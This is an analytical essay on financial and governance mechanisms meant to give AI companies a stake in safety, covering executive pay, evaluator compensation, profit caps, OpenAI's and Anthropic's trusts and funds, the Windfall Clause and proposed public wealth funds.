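To isolate the effect of pay, Bennett and colleagues used differences in inside debt that they could attribute to the executive's age and the state's income tax rate, and the result held up. This method works only if age and tax rates affect a bank's risk through pay alone. That is doubtful for age, which the paper elsewhere treats as a possible sign of an executive's appetite for risk. It is also doubtful for tax rates, since Florida and Nevada have no state income tax and had two of the worst housing crashes.

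A pension that only reveals which AI executives are cautious would not make anyone else cautious. If a law forced every AI executive to take one, outsiders could no longer learn anything from who had accepted it.

Even a causal effect might not carry over to AI. When a bank fails, its chief executive can lose pension money and its creditors can lose what they lent. Anthropic might stay solvent after causing damage on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, and its executives would then collect any deferred pay in full. The bankers' incentives were also still much closer to those of shareholders than to those of creditors, on average. In the theory that Bennett and colleagues were testing, an executive stops favouring shareholders only when the executive's ratio of inside debt to shares equals the company's ratio of debt to equity. The first ratio averaged 0.37 in the study, and the second averaged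 5.34. An AI developer's largest potential creditors are the victims of an accident, who do not appear in its accounts until the accident happens.

### Britain's rules on bonuses

Under rules British regulators introduced after the 2008 crisis, a large bank can cancel or claw back a banker's bonus for misconduct or a serious failure of risk management, even if the bank has not gone bankrupt. Clawback applies for at least seven years after the award, and for up to ten if a senior manager is under investigation. Senior managers had to wait seven years for the last of their deferred bonus, and received none of it before the third year.

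In October 2025, Britain's bank regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority, cut the wait for bankers' deferred bonuses to four years and let payments begin after one year, to make British banks more competitive. A bank that discovers a failure in year five must now try to recover money from the banker. Under the old rule, it would still have held some of the bonus.

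AI companies would probably press for the same change. Their senior researchers can easily move to a rival, so a developer that made its staff wait ten years for their money would lose some of them to developers that did not. A national rule for the whole industry would solve this problem within the country, but researchers could still leave for developers abroad.

### How Anthropic pays its executives and staff

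AI executives wait much less time for their pay than British bankers did. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, received nearly $18 million in 2025, including $9.26 million in stock awards and $4.03 million in options, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options*. The options vested monthly that year. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the stock awards vest quarterly, with the first twelfth due in February 2026, so an executive who stays should own all of them within about three years. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, received 14 million options in 2024 on the usual four-year schedule.

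Anthropic says it aims to keep its leaders and align their incentives with long-term shareholder value, according to NDTV Profit. The reported conditions on its stock awards are that the executive stays and that the company goes public, and neither condition concerns safety.

Boards can attach unusual conditions to executive pay. SpaceX has promised Elon Musk extra shares if its market value reaches $7.5 trillion and it puts a million people on Mars, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025*. SpaceX could make part of that award depend on the safety of xAI's models.

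A safety condition that would take $10 million from an executive after a serious accident would also give that executive a reason to conceal the accident or argue that it was not serious. The directors who would enforce the condition work with the executive and may be embarrassed by the accident too. An outside body would have to decide whether the accident met the condition's definition, and someone would have to check that the executive had not hedged against the loss.

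After the November 2026 offering, agreements restricted the sale of about 15.5 billion Anthropic shares, including shares staff could obtain through options and other awards, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Staff and directors other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, worth $26 billion at the offer price. About 1.6 billion shares become eligible for sale within 76 days. The founders' shares are locked for 365 days, but the founders can transfer up to 29% of them starting no later than mid-May 2027, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*.

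According to Mint, many employees must wait 60 days, twice the legal minimum, between setting up a trading plan and making the first sale. This may help with safety by accident, because someone who sees an alarming test result can't set up a plan and sell the next morning.

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have been able to sell shares before a stock market listing. Anthropic bought back shares in June 2025, and Financial Express reports that Dario Amodei and the company's president, Daniela Amodei, each had $1.15 million from the buyback counted in their pay. In October 2025, OpenAI let current and former staff sell about $6.6 billion of shares to outside investors. It is reasonable for people who have worked for years on a risky technology to diversify their savings, but these sales also shorten the period in which a later failure would cost them money.

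Severance terms could protect people who object to a release. Rao would receive a year's salary and extra vesting if Anthropic dismissed him without cause or he left for "good reason", according to another Financial Express article on the offering. If a contract counted an order to approve an unsafe release as a good reason, an employee could resign over it and lose fewer shares. Ordinary engineers would probably need this protection more than a chief financial officer.

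### Paying the people who judge risk in cash

Employees who test models for dangerous behaviour often own shares in the company, like their colleagues. An evaluator with $5 million of shares would lose $1 million by reporting a problem that delays a release and lowers the share price by 20%. Some people in AI safety therefore argue that companies should pay evaluators entirely in cash.

The expense would be small for a leading developer. Replacing $600,000 of shares a year for each of 50 evaluators would cost $30 million a year, and Anthropic has just raised more than 3,000 times that. The evaluators would also have to sell the shares they already owned, or their conflict of interest would remain.

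The best reply is that a warning is more believable when the person giving it loses money by doing so. Executives will find it harder to dismiss an alarm from a colleague who has just become poorer by raising it than one from someone with nothing to lose. Colleagues may also be more loyal to an evaluator whom the company treats like everyone else. Supporters of cash pay answer that a company should act on the evidence for a warning, whatever it cost the person who gave it. Their opponents agree that it should, but doubt that AI companies do.

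Owning shares makes an evaluator more credible when they call a model dangerous, but less credible when they call it safe. Regulators, insurers and the public rely on the judgment that a model is safe every time a company releases one, so on balance credibility seems to be a reason to pay evaluators in cash rather than shares.

Cash may also avoid a problem with outside overseers, because an employee with a cash salary can have inside knowledge without a financial conflict. The legal scholar Gad Weiss argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that directors with no financial interest usually know less about the technology than the founders do. They may block a harmless product because they wrongly suspect that money has biased the founders' judgment.

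A more radical proposal is to pay evaluators nothing until events prove a warning right, and then award a huge prize. This would exclude anyone who could not afford to wait. It would also fail to reward the most useful warnings, because a company that acts on a warning may prevent the event that would have proved the warning right.

Paying evaluators in cash achieves little if the people who can overrule them own shares. Near the top of the company, Anthropic has been inconsistent about separating oversight from share ownership. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who generally choose a majority of the board, as "financially disinterested", and Financial Express reports that the trust's chair receives a fixed annual fee. But from 2027 the company will pay each outside director $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in stock, so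 about three-quarters of a director's basic pay will be in shares.

### Capping investors' profits

In 2019 OpenAI capped what investors and employees could earn from their stakes, with anything above the cap going to its nonprofit parent. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in. The caps were meant partly to share the wealth, but OpenAI also hoped that people with less to gain would give more weight to safety. It dropped the caps when it restructured in October 2025.

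Weiss objects that a cap can also remove an owner's reason to protect the company's long-term value. His example is a startup worth $100 million with two equal owners. Its managers want to add a safety feature that has a 50% chance of raising the company's value to $120 million, by preventing lawsuits, and a 50% chance of lowering it to $90 million, because of the development cost. An uncapped owner gains $2.5 million on average and agrees. The other owner's answer depends on the cap:

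| Cap | Payout without the feature | Payout if value rises | Payout if value falls | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5m | $5m | $5m | None |
| $50 million | $50m | $50m | $45m | Loss of $2.5m |
| $500 million | $50m | $60m | $45m | Gain of $2.5m |

A very high cap has no effect, and a very low one makes the owner financially indifferent, so even a slight concern for the public would determine the owner's choice. The $50 million cap is the harmful one because the owner bears half of any loss and gets none of the gain.

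The objection holds for this feature only if safety is a gamble. A capped owner resembles a banker with a large pension, since both have a fixed sum to lose and little to gain from taking risks. Suppose a company worth $200 million has a 5% chance of losing everything and can remove that risk for $12 million. An uncapped half-owner expects $95 million without the safeguard and $94 million with it, so refuses it. An owner capped at $50 million expects $47.5 million without it and $50 million with it, so accepts it, because the cost comes out of money that would have gone to the nonprofit. A cap set well below what the owner would otherwise receive can therefore improve decisions about risks that could ruin the company. Like inside debt, a cap does nothing about harm that the company can easily survive.

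Weiss's other objection, that many investors in AI companies want something besides a return on their shares, is harder to answer. Deals involving corporate investors accounted for 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI startups in 2023, and in a survey of 79 corporate venture funds, only 11% put financial goals ahead of strategic ones. A technology company that invests to get early access to a model, or to sell computing power to its developer, can profit from a faster release even if it earns nothing more on its shares.

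## Endowments that hold AI shares or safety money

An endowment is a pool of assets that a foundation or trust must hold or spend for a stated purpose. It can contain the developer's own shares, unrelated investments, or only a promise of future profits. OpenAI's nonprofit parent held such a promise until October 2025, when the company dropped its profit caps and the nonprofit exchanged its claim on any profits above them for ordinary shares.

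| What the endowment holds | Who may spend it | What binds them | After a major AI failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own shares | A foundation's directors, or the developer's board if it owns the fund | A charitable or public purpose, sometimes state attorneys general | It shrinks with the share price, and bankruptcy could wipe it out |
| Diversified assets | Trustees, usually only on listed costs | The trust's terms and a regulator | It keeps most of its value, but may be too small |
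| A promise of future profits | Whoever the contract names to distribute the money | The contract | It may never receive anything |

### Why an endowment of shares shrinks when people need it

Suppose two endowments have $100 billion each. One holds only shares in a single AI developer, and the other holds shares and bonds from around the world. The developer's model then causes an accident that costs the public $150 billion. The developer's shares fall by 80%, and the mixed portfolio loses 15% as the shock spreads. The first endowment now has $20 billion and could pay for 13% of the damage. The second has $85 billion and could pay for 57%.

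If an accident bankrupts the developer, an endowment made up of its shares will probably be worth nothing, because lenders and victims are paid before shareholders. Even if the developer stays solvent, a foundation that owns a quarter of the company in effect bears a quarter of every settlement.

Trustees can protect an endowment from a developer's failure by selling the developer's shares early and buying other assets, but this also removes most of the endowment's financial stake in the developer's safety. Money gives its holder a financial reason to prevent a disaster only if the disaster would wipe it out, in which case it can't help the victims. An ordinary index fund is a poor compromise because AI companies and their suppliers now make up so much of the stock market. A fund meant to pay for AI harm should probably exclude those companies.

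### The OpenAI Foundation

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, is the largest endowment of a developer's own shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it received 26% of the company in the restructuring, worth about $130 billion at the time. Board chair Bret Taylor wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that this gave the nonprofit a direct path to major resources before the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most human work). Under the earlier caps on investors' returns, the nonprofit would have had to wait until investors had collected their maximum. The change gives it much more if OpenAI does fairly well, but a smaller claim if OpenAI's profits are almost unlimited.

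The OpenAI Foundation's stake has probably fallen below 26%. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion including the new money, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC*. If all of that money bought new shares and the Foundation bought none, its stake fell to about 22%. At November's valuation of $1.25 trillion, 22% is worth $275 billion, before subtracting dilution from the November round.

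The Foundation also has a warrant, which is a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's share price after 15 years is more than ten times its 2025 level. The price would have to grow by an average of 16.6% a year until 2040 to reach that threshold. The further the price is above the threshold by then, the more shares the Foundation receives.

The warrant lasts far longer than any executive's pay. An AI disaster in 2036 could still make it worthless, so it gives the Foundation a financial reason to care about the 2030s. But a warrant is a kind of call option, and holders of call options benefit from risk. Suppose one strategy is certain to multiply the share price by eight, while another has an even chance of multiplying it by 16 or reducing it to zero. The Foundation's ordinary shares are worth the same on average under both strategies, but the warrant can pay only under the second.

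At the end of 2025, the Foundation's shares were worth about $140.2 billion and its rights to more shares $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.03% of the value of its shares, though it had owned them for only two months. At the time of the restructuring, it also committed $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI. To spend that much, it will have to sell many of its shares, and the amount it can raise depends on OpenAI's share price at the time.

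The Foundation has more formal power over safety than any other shareholder in the industry. It appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. Its Safety and Security Committee oversees safety across OpenAI and can halt the release of a model. These powers come from special voting rights rather than from its 26% stake. The Foundation could therefore presumably diversify without losing control, so it lacks the usual reason for keeping all of an endowment in one company.

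The Foundation oversees the company, but the two boards have mostly the same members. After the restructuring, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. OpenAI promised that a second director would leave the company's board within a year. Even then, if that board approved a reckless release, six of the eight people with the power to remove it would be voting on their own conduct.

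The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried doubts that this arrangement will protect either investors or safety. He says in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino 2026) that the present directors, whom Altman selected, are unlikely to do anything drastic, but that their successors will be no more constrained than the directors who fired Altman in 2023. Those directors reportedly acted partly out of concern about safety. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman returned within days, and the directors most worried about safety lost their seats.

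Outsiders have some influence through the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who negotiated with OpenAI for almost a year before the restructuring and require the Foundation to focus on safety. More than 60 organisations have formed a coalition, Eyes on OpenAI, to press for the charitable assets to stay in charitable use, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. If OpenAI's structure deters investors when it tries to go public, Fried would not be surprised if it asked the attorneys general for looser terms.

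### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors, but the special share that gives it this right has no claim on profits or assets, according to Financial Express. The Trust therefore has no financial stake in long-run safety, since nobody in it gains or loses money depending on Anthropic's safety record.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains this choice in terms of externalities. Directors normally look after shareholders, because shareholders elect them, can sue them and pay them partly in shares. Anthropic expected AI to have unusually large effects on people who own no shares, so it wanted most of its directors to answer to others as well as shareholders. It expected the trustees to leave ordinary business alone and concentrate on extreme events, for instance by making sure that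 the company's leaders tested new models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to release them.

The Trust has a legal duty to use its powers so that Anthropic balances its shareholders' interests with those of the public. Because it is a "purpose trust", which serves an aim rather than named beneficiaries, an ordinary citizen probably could not sue the trustees for neglecting that duty. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The first five included Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on making AI systems do what people intend. According to Anthropic, the newest trustee, the physicist Christopher Stubbs, joined in October 2026.

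Kingston, a business ethics professor, noted in an online discussion that the Trust's appointees became a majority of the board only on 14 April 2026, when the Trust chose Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Narasimhan now sits on the board's safety and risk committee with Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The Trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, so it would have to appoint directors willing to do so. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes what the Trust may and may not do.

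An AI disaster would leave the Trust's voting rights intact. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that, according to the prospectus, these rights do not depend on an economic stake and cannot be diluted. A foundation that had lost 80% of its wealth might be desperate for the developer to recover, whereas the trustees could shut down a dangerous product without making themselves poorer. But trustees who fail to act lose only their reputations, and the Trust has no pool of money for victims.

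Other people can overrule Anthropic's Trust. From the start, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust without its consent, and the required majority was to rise as the Trust gained power. Anthropic called these provisions "failsafe" because the structure was an experiment and might need correcting. The seven founders have since acquired a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

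Fried considers the shareholders' power to end the Trust its best feature, because trustees who might lose their position will not go too far. His example of guardians without such a limit is the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed that these directors could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 they decided to stop sales through the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost more than $20 billion of market value within months, though other factors may have contributed. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights.

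Fried and his co-author, Idan Reiter, found only three cases of guardians who could override investors: that story, OpenAI's in 2023, and Anthropic. The first two show that guardians can lose a dispute they are legally entitled to win. Trustees who back down whenever investors object strongly will not stop a very profitable release, which is the kind Anthropic said it needed a trust for.

### Anthropic's fund and the founders' pledges

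Anthropic has an endowment that the Trust does not control. In October 2026 the company committed 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund that would support nonprofits, pay particular groups of people, or help workers displaced by AI. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* that the fund would be a company wholly owned by Anthropic. The shares carry no votes while the fund holds them.

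The fund has nearly 850 million shares, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. Their value rose from $63 billion on 25 November to $104 billion on 3 December, without Anthropic's models becoming any safer. The fund could raise cash by selling shares or, eventually, by collecting dividends. When Boston 25 News' *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* appeared in October, Anthropic had not decided how the fund would raise cash or who would choose the recipients.

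Anthropic owns the fund, so if the company went bankrupt, its creditors might well have a claim on the fund's assets. This would hardly matter if the fund held only Anthropic shares, which would be nearly worthless by then, but it would matter a lot if the fund had diversified. Money meant to outlast the company would be safer in an independent foundation.

The fund also grows at the wrong time to insure against disaster. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company's shares once the price reaches $124.50, which is 50% above the $83 offer price. On 3 December the shares stood at $122.18, so a rise of less than 2% would have allowed the board to add shares worth about $42 billion. A fund for victims would need the opposite trigger, with the company owing it more after a serious incident. Even then, cash would work better than shares, because the company would have to issue far more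 shares to raise the same sum once the price had fallen.

Anthropic's seven founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Their holdings at the end of September, as listed by Financial Express, add up to about 1.7 billion shares. At the price on 3 December, the pledged shares were worth about $166 billion. The rest were worth about $42 billion, or $6 billion per founder, so the founders still have a lot to lose after the pledge.

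Until founders hand over pledged shares, they decide when and to whom to give them. American courts may enforce a pledge if a particular charity has relied on it or given something in return, but a general promise to be generous gives nobody an obvious right to sue. An irrevocable transfer to an independent foundation would remove this uncertainty, but the founder would no longer gain or lose money as the value of those shares changed. Making the gift more reliable therefore weakens the founder's financial stake.

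Employees have made pledges too, and Anthropic has promised to match them with its own shares, at three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. It has reserved more than 550 million shares for the matches. UA.News reports an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion and the company will add $53 billion. Some of the shares may go into donor-advised funds, accounts in which donors give up the money at once but recommend later how to spend it. According to thezvi, the pledges also affect control of the company, because employees hold special votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged, and these votes could help the founders overrule the Trust.

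Much of this money will probably go to AI safety research. If the donors and their funds still hold Anthropic shares when one of its models causes a disaster, safety researchers' budgets will fall just as governments start asking them for help. Recipients could avoid this by selling donated shares as soon as they arrive, as many charities already do.

### Companies that foundations already own

Foundations have controlled large companies in Denmark for more than a century. The brewer J. C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 to support science, and later left it his brewery. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. Each foundation owns less than a third of its company but has about three-quarters of the votes, because its shares carry more votes than the public's.

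Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, compared Danish companies owned by foundations with others. The foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often, had steadier earnings and survived longer. A widely quoted Danish estimate puts their chance of surviving 40 years at about 60%, compared with 10% for other companies.

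The survival gap probably overstates the benefit of foundation ownership. A founder can give away only a company that has lasted long enough to be worth giving, and Jacobsen's brewery was already 29 years old when he created his foundation. Cautious founders may also be more likely to choose a foundation, just as cautious executives may choose jobs with good pensions. Finally, companies often disappear because another company buys them. A controlling foundation can refuse to sell, so its company may survive longer without being better run.

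Low debt and patient owners would still be useful in an AI developer. A developer with little debt is further from bankruptcy, so its owners have more to lose from an accident. A foundation that never intends to sell will still own its shares when a slow harm appears. But these owners take a long view of the company's survival and profits, and the Danish studies don't test whether foundations reduce harm to outsiders that costs the company nothing.

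In 2025, after Novo Nordisk's shares had lost more than half their value, the foundation that controls the company demanded faster changes to its board. The chair and the other independent directors agreed to leave, and the foundation's own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, took over as chair of the company. A foundation with enough votes can evidently replace a board within weeks. This one acted because the company was losing ground to a competitor, and an AI foundation might respond to the same pressure by wanting faster releases.

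The rules that bind foundations also change. Carlsberg's foundation once had to own at least 51% of the company. In 2007 it lowered that minimum to 25% of the shares, while keeping a majority of the votes, which let Carlsberg issue new shares for a large acquisition. The foundation kept control, but its financial share fell when the company needed capital, and OpenAI and Anthropic need far more capital than a brewery does.

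### Money set aside for dismantling reactors

Nuclear decommissioning trusts are the best precedent for an endowment of diversified assets. A reactor has to be dismantled after it closes and stops earning money, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires owners to show in advance that they can pay for it. Most owners put money into an external trust during the plant's working life, and the trustee may release it only for decommissioning. Owners report the trust's balance to the commission at least every two years.

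The commission lets owners assume that the money will grow by 2% a year after inflation. If dismantling will cost $800 million in 40 years, a fund of $362 million is enough today. But if an accident closes the plant after 20 years, the fund will have grown to only $538 million, which is $262 million short. The gap will usually be larger, because an accident usually makes the work more expensive. An AI fund that built up slowly would have the same weakness, since a disaster could come before the fund was full.

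Shortfalls have occurred even without an accident. After the 2008 financial crisis reduced the value of decommissioning funds, the commission asked the owners of 18 plants whether they had enough. When Vermont Yankee closed in 2014, its trust held about $665 million. Its owner, Entergy, estimated the total cost at $1.24 billion, including the storage of used fuel, which the commission's minimum does not cover. Entergy planned to leave the plant standing for decades while the fund grew, but it later sold the plant to NorthStar, a demolition company that agreed to finish most of the work by 2030.

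In theory, waiting solved Entergy's problem because a closed reactor becomes less radioactive over time. Waiting does not make a model with public weights safer, and victims need their money soon after the harm.

Britain had a worse experience. The government had to rescue British Energy, which ran most of the country's nuclear stations, after it nearly collapsed in 2002. The fund for dismantling its reactors then received a right to part of the company's future cash, which it could convert into shares. It raised several billion pounds by selling those shares before and during the takeover by the French company EDF. An endowment tied to the operator's success can therefore do well if the operator recovers and the endowment sells in time. But most of the proceeds went into a government account that paid little interest, while the expected cost of dismantling the reactors roughly doubled. In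 2022 Britain's National Audit Office put that cost at £23.5 billion and taxpayers' recent contributions at £10.7 billion.

These trusts have still done better than the coal companies' self-bonds, because they held real money when the plants closed. Their main failure was in estimating the cost, and engineers know much more about dismantling a reactor than anyone knows about cleaning up after an AI disaster.

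An AI version could collect a percentage of each developer's revenue. A 1% levy on Anthropic's revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 would raise $168 million a quarter and take almost 15 years to reach $10 billion, ignoring growth. The levy would give the developer a stake in safety if unspent money were returned after a long period without harm, like a deposit paid in instalments. If the fund kept the money forever, the levy would be a tax that developers paid regardless of how careful they were.

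### The Windfall Clause

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed that AI companies bind themselves to donate part of their profits if those profits ever exceeded any company's in history. A company would pay nothing when it signed. The researchers worried mainly that AI might take away many people's jobs while a few companies' shareholders collected most of the gains.

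They suggest defining a windfall as annual profit, before income tax, of at least 1% of the world's total output. The percentage that a company owes would rise with its profits, and it would owe small amounts as it approached the threshold. Suppose that world output is $120 trillion and that a contract takes nothing from profits below 0.1% of output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% of profits between 1% and 10%. A company that earned $3 trillion would owe

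1% × ($1.2 trillion − $0.12 trillion) + 20% × ($3 trillion − $1.2 trillion) = $10.8 billion + $360 billion ≈ $371 billion

That is about 12% of its profit. Anthropic is far from owing anything on this scale. Its annualized third-quarter revenue is $67 billion, and even if all of it were profit, it would be only about half of the $120 billion at which payments begin. But revenue grew 45% from the previous quarter, and eight more quarters of such growth would take annual revenue above $1.2 trillion. That growth rate is unlikely to last, but a windfall is less far-fetched than it was in 2020.

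The money would go to a "distributor", an organisation that signs the contract with the company and spends what it receives for the common good. As a party to the contract, the distributor would have a clear right to sue if the company didn't pay. The company could still try to reduce the profit it had to share, for example by selling its models cheaply to an affiliate that had not signed, or by spending its income on computing power. A company that earned more than most governments collect in tax would also be hard to sue.

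Directors of American companies must normally act in the company's interests, and shareholders might object to such a large gift. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing is lawful because a windfall is so unlikely that the promise costs little on average, while it may improve relations with employees, customers and governments. That argument is strongest for a company that signs early, because once a windfall looks likely, directors would be giving away something valuable. However, OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors may weigh the public's interests against the shareholders'.

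Investors might also put their money into a rival that had not signed. The same reply, that a small chance of paying is a small cost, is only partly convincing here, because much of a developer's expected profit can come from the unlikely case in which it pays. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance of earning $3 trillion a year and otherwise earns $100 billion. It would pay only in the first case, but that case accounts for 38% of its expected profit. The clause would take an average of $7.4 billion a year out of an expected $158 billion, or nearly 5%, enough for investors who buy AI shares mainly in the hope of a spectacular success to notice.

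Investors might care less if a windfall came with such abundance that extra money hardly mattered, as in the "bliss" that Andrews and Farboodi describe. They would care more in Chen's scenario, where people buy AI shares to protect themselves against losing their livelihoods to AI. The objection applies mostly to a developer signing alone, because investors would have no close substitute if every leading developer signed.

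The clause gives a company only a weak stake in safety. The company pays the same whether it earned its windfall safely or by imposing huge risks on everyone else, and after a disaster it may have no windfall to share. The clause's best effect on safety may be indirect, since Tan's model suggests that a smaller prize for the winner gives developers less reason to race.

The promise would also have to last until the money arrived. The parties to a contract can usually agree to change it, and a distributor that needed money today might accept a modest payment to give up a claim on trillions later. OpenAI's profit caps were a similar promise, made when enormous profits seemed remote. OpenAI replaced them after six years, when investors had begun to take those profits seriously.

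## Giving the public a share of AI companies

A public fund that already owned part of OpenAI would not have to rely on a promise of future profits. It could also keep its shares for decades, whereas founders and employees may sell theirs before a slow-developing harm appears. This is an asset-building design, meaning it gives citizens a share of AI's returns, either directly or through a fund.

There are four main proposals. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed letting people and governments all over the world invest in AI companies. In April 2026, OpenAI called for a Public Wealth Fund in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a set of policy ideas. By that summer its chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly offered the US government 5% of the company. In June, Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator,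 introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), which would take half of every large AI company.

| Proposal | Who holds the shares | How they get them | Votes | Diversified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Wealth Fund | A public fund | Undecided | Not specified | Yes, across AI companies and companies that use AI |
| Altman's 5% stake | A government fund | Gift from developers | Not reported | No |
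| Sanders's bill | A trust fund in the US Treasury | Levy, paid in new shares | Half of all votes, plus board seats | No |
| Open Global Investment | Anyone who buys, including states and charities | Purchase | Depends on the class of share | Each investor decides |

The first two proposals aim to share wealth. Sanders's bill has the same main aim, but it would also give the public votes that a commission could use to make AI safer. Bostrom mainly wants to prevent extreme concentrations of power and conflict between countries, and leaves most safety rules to governments. In all four proposals, safety would affect how much money anyone receives only by affecting profits.

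### What the four choices change

A state fund can hold shares for a very long time, but politicians decide what to do with the income. Personal accounts are harder for a government to take money from, though their owners may sell too soon. Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, and many people sold theirs cheaply to buyers who came to own the companies. A 2025 US law avoids this problem by putting $1,000 into an index fund for every child born from 2025 to 2028 and locking it until they are adults. If ownership is left to individual investors, only people with savings benefit. The richest 10% of Americans own 93% of all shares, according to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*.

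A gift of shares costs taxpayers nothing but depends on the company's goodwill, and a levy needs a law. As Zuckerman (2026) points out in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, the US government would have to borrow to buy shares because it already runs a deficit. If it borrowed $100 billion at 4.5% and paid citizens 5% of the fund each year, citizens would receive $5 billion and the interest would cost $4.5 billion. Unless the shares kept rising, taxpayers would in effect be paying most of their own dividend.

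Votes matter most for safety. The company in the earlier example is worth 100, has a 1% chance of causing harm of 1,000, and could remove the risk with a safeguard that costs 5. Its owners expect to lose only 1 without the safeguard, so they refuse to buy it. If a public fund takes half of the shares, the private owners bear 2.5 of the cost and 0.5 of the expected loss, so they still refuse. The public would want the safeguard, because its half of the cost is 2.5 and it expects to lose 9.5 otherwise (9 as victims and 0.5 as owners). But without votes it can't make the company buy the safeguard, however many shares it has.

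Whether the fund should diversify depends on its purpose. AI shares would suit a fund meant to help people who lose their jobs because AI works very well, since the shares would probably be worth a lot by then. They would be a poor way to compensate victims of an AI accident, for the same reason that an endowment of a developer's own shares would be.

### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

OpenAI's fund would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no investments. It would buy long-term assets in AI companies and in businesses that adopt AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI's paper discusses safety separately, and the passage on the fund doesn't link payments to how safe AI turns out to be.

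The passage calls for policymakers and AI companies to work out together how to "seed" the fund, but does not settle who would pay. Gardels quotes an earlier, more specific plan from Altman, under which every company valued above a set threshold would hand over shares worth 2.5% of its market value each year. If the fund never sold any shares, it would own almost exactly 5% of each company after two years, 22% after ten and half after about 28. Altman later offered the public 5% as a single gift.

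Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age Is a Policymercial* dismisses the paper as marketing presented as policy, and says one of its sections gives government no stated role. OpenAI describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory", and Gardels argues that they deserve attention because politicians have offered nothing as comprehensive. That is a reasonable defence of the paper as a whole, but whether AI companies would pay anything under the proposed fund depends on details the paper leaves out. A fund that bought their shares with taxpayers' money might even raise their share prices.

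By 9 June OpenAI had received more than 400 responses to the paper and had stopped taking new ones. It was choosing researchers for grants of up to $100,000 to work on these and related ideas. The fund is still only a proposal, although Sanders's bill quotes OpenAI's description of it to argue that the industry supports public ownership.

### What 5% of OpenAI would be worth

On 2 July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was discussing giving 5% of its shares to a government vehicle. The newspaper compared the plan with the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil money, according to Ziady (2026) in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*. Under the plan, other American developers would also give 5%. Altman first suggested a government stake to the Trump administration in early 2025, according to Avcioglu (2026) in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake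 for US government amid Washington pressure*. Thubron (2026) wrote in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* that Anthropic was reportedly not taking part in such talks.

The table shows what several public stakes would be worth to each of about 342 million US residents. The yearly payments use 3%, the limit Norway sets itself, and 5%, the limit in Alaska.

| Stake | Total value | Value per resident | Yearly payment at 3% | Yearly payment at 5% |
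|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at March's valuation of $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $125 | $3.74 | $6.23 |
| 5% of OpenAI at November's valuation of $1.25 trillion | $62.5 billion | $183 | $5.48 | $9.14 |
| 5% of six large AI companies | $800 billion | $2,339 | $70 | $117 |
| Half of all large AI companies, by Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $20,468 | $614 | $1,023 |

OpenAI's stake alone would buy each American one sandwich a year. In *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, Hill and Menke put the total at $800 billion if Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia gave the same share as OpenAI. They call even this far too little, comparing it with a national debt on course to exceed $48 trillion by 2030.

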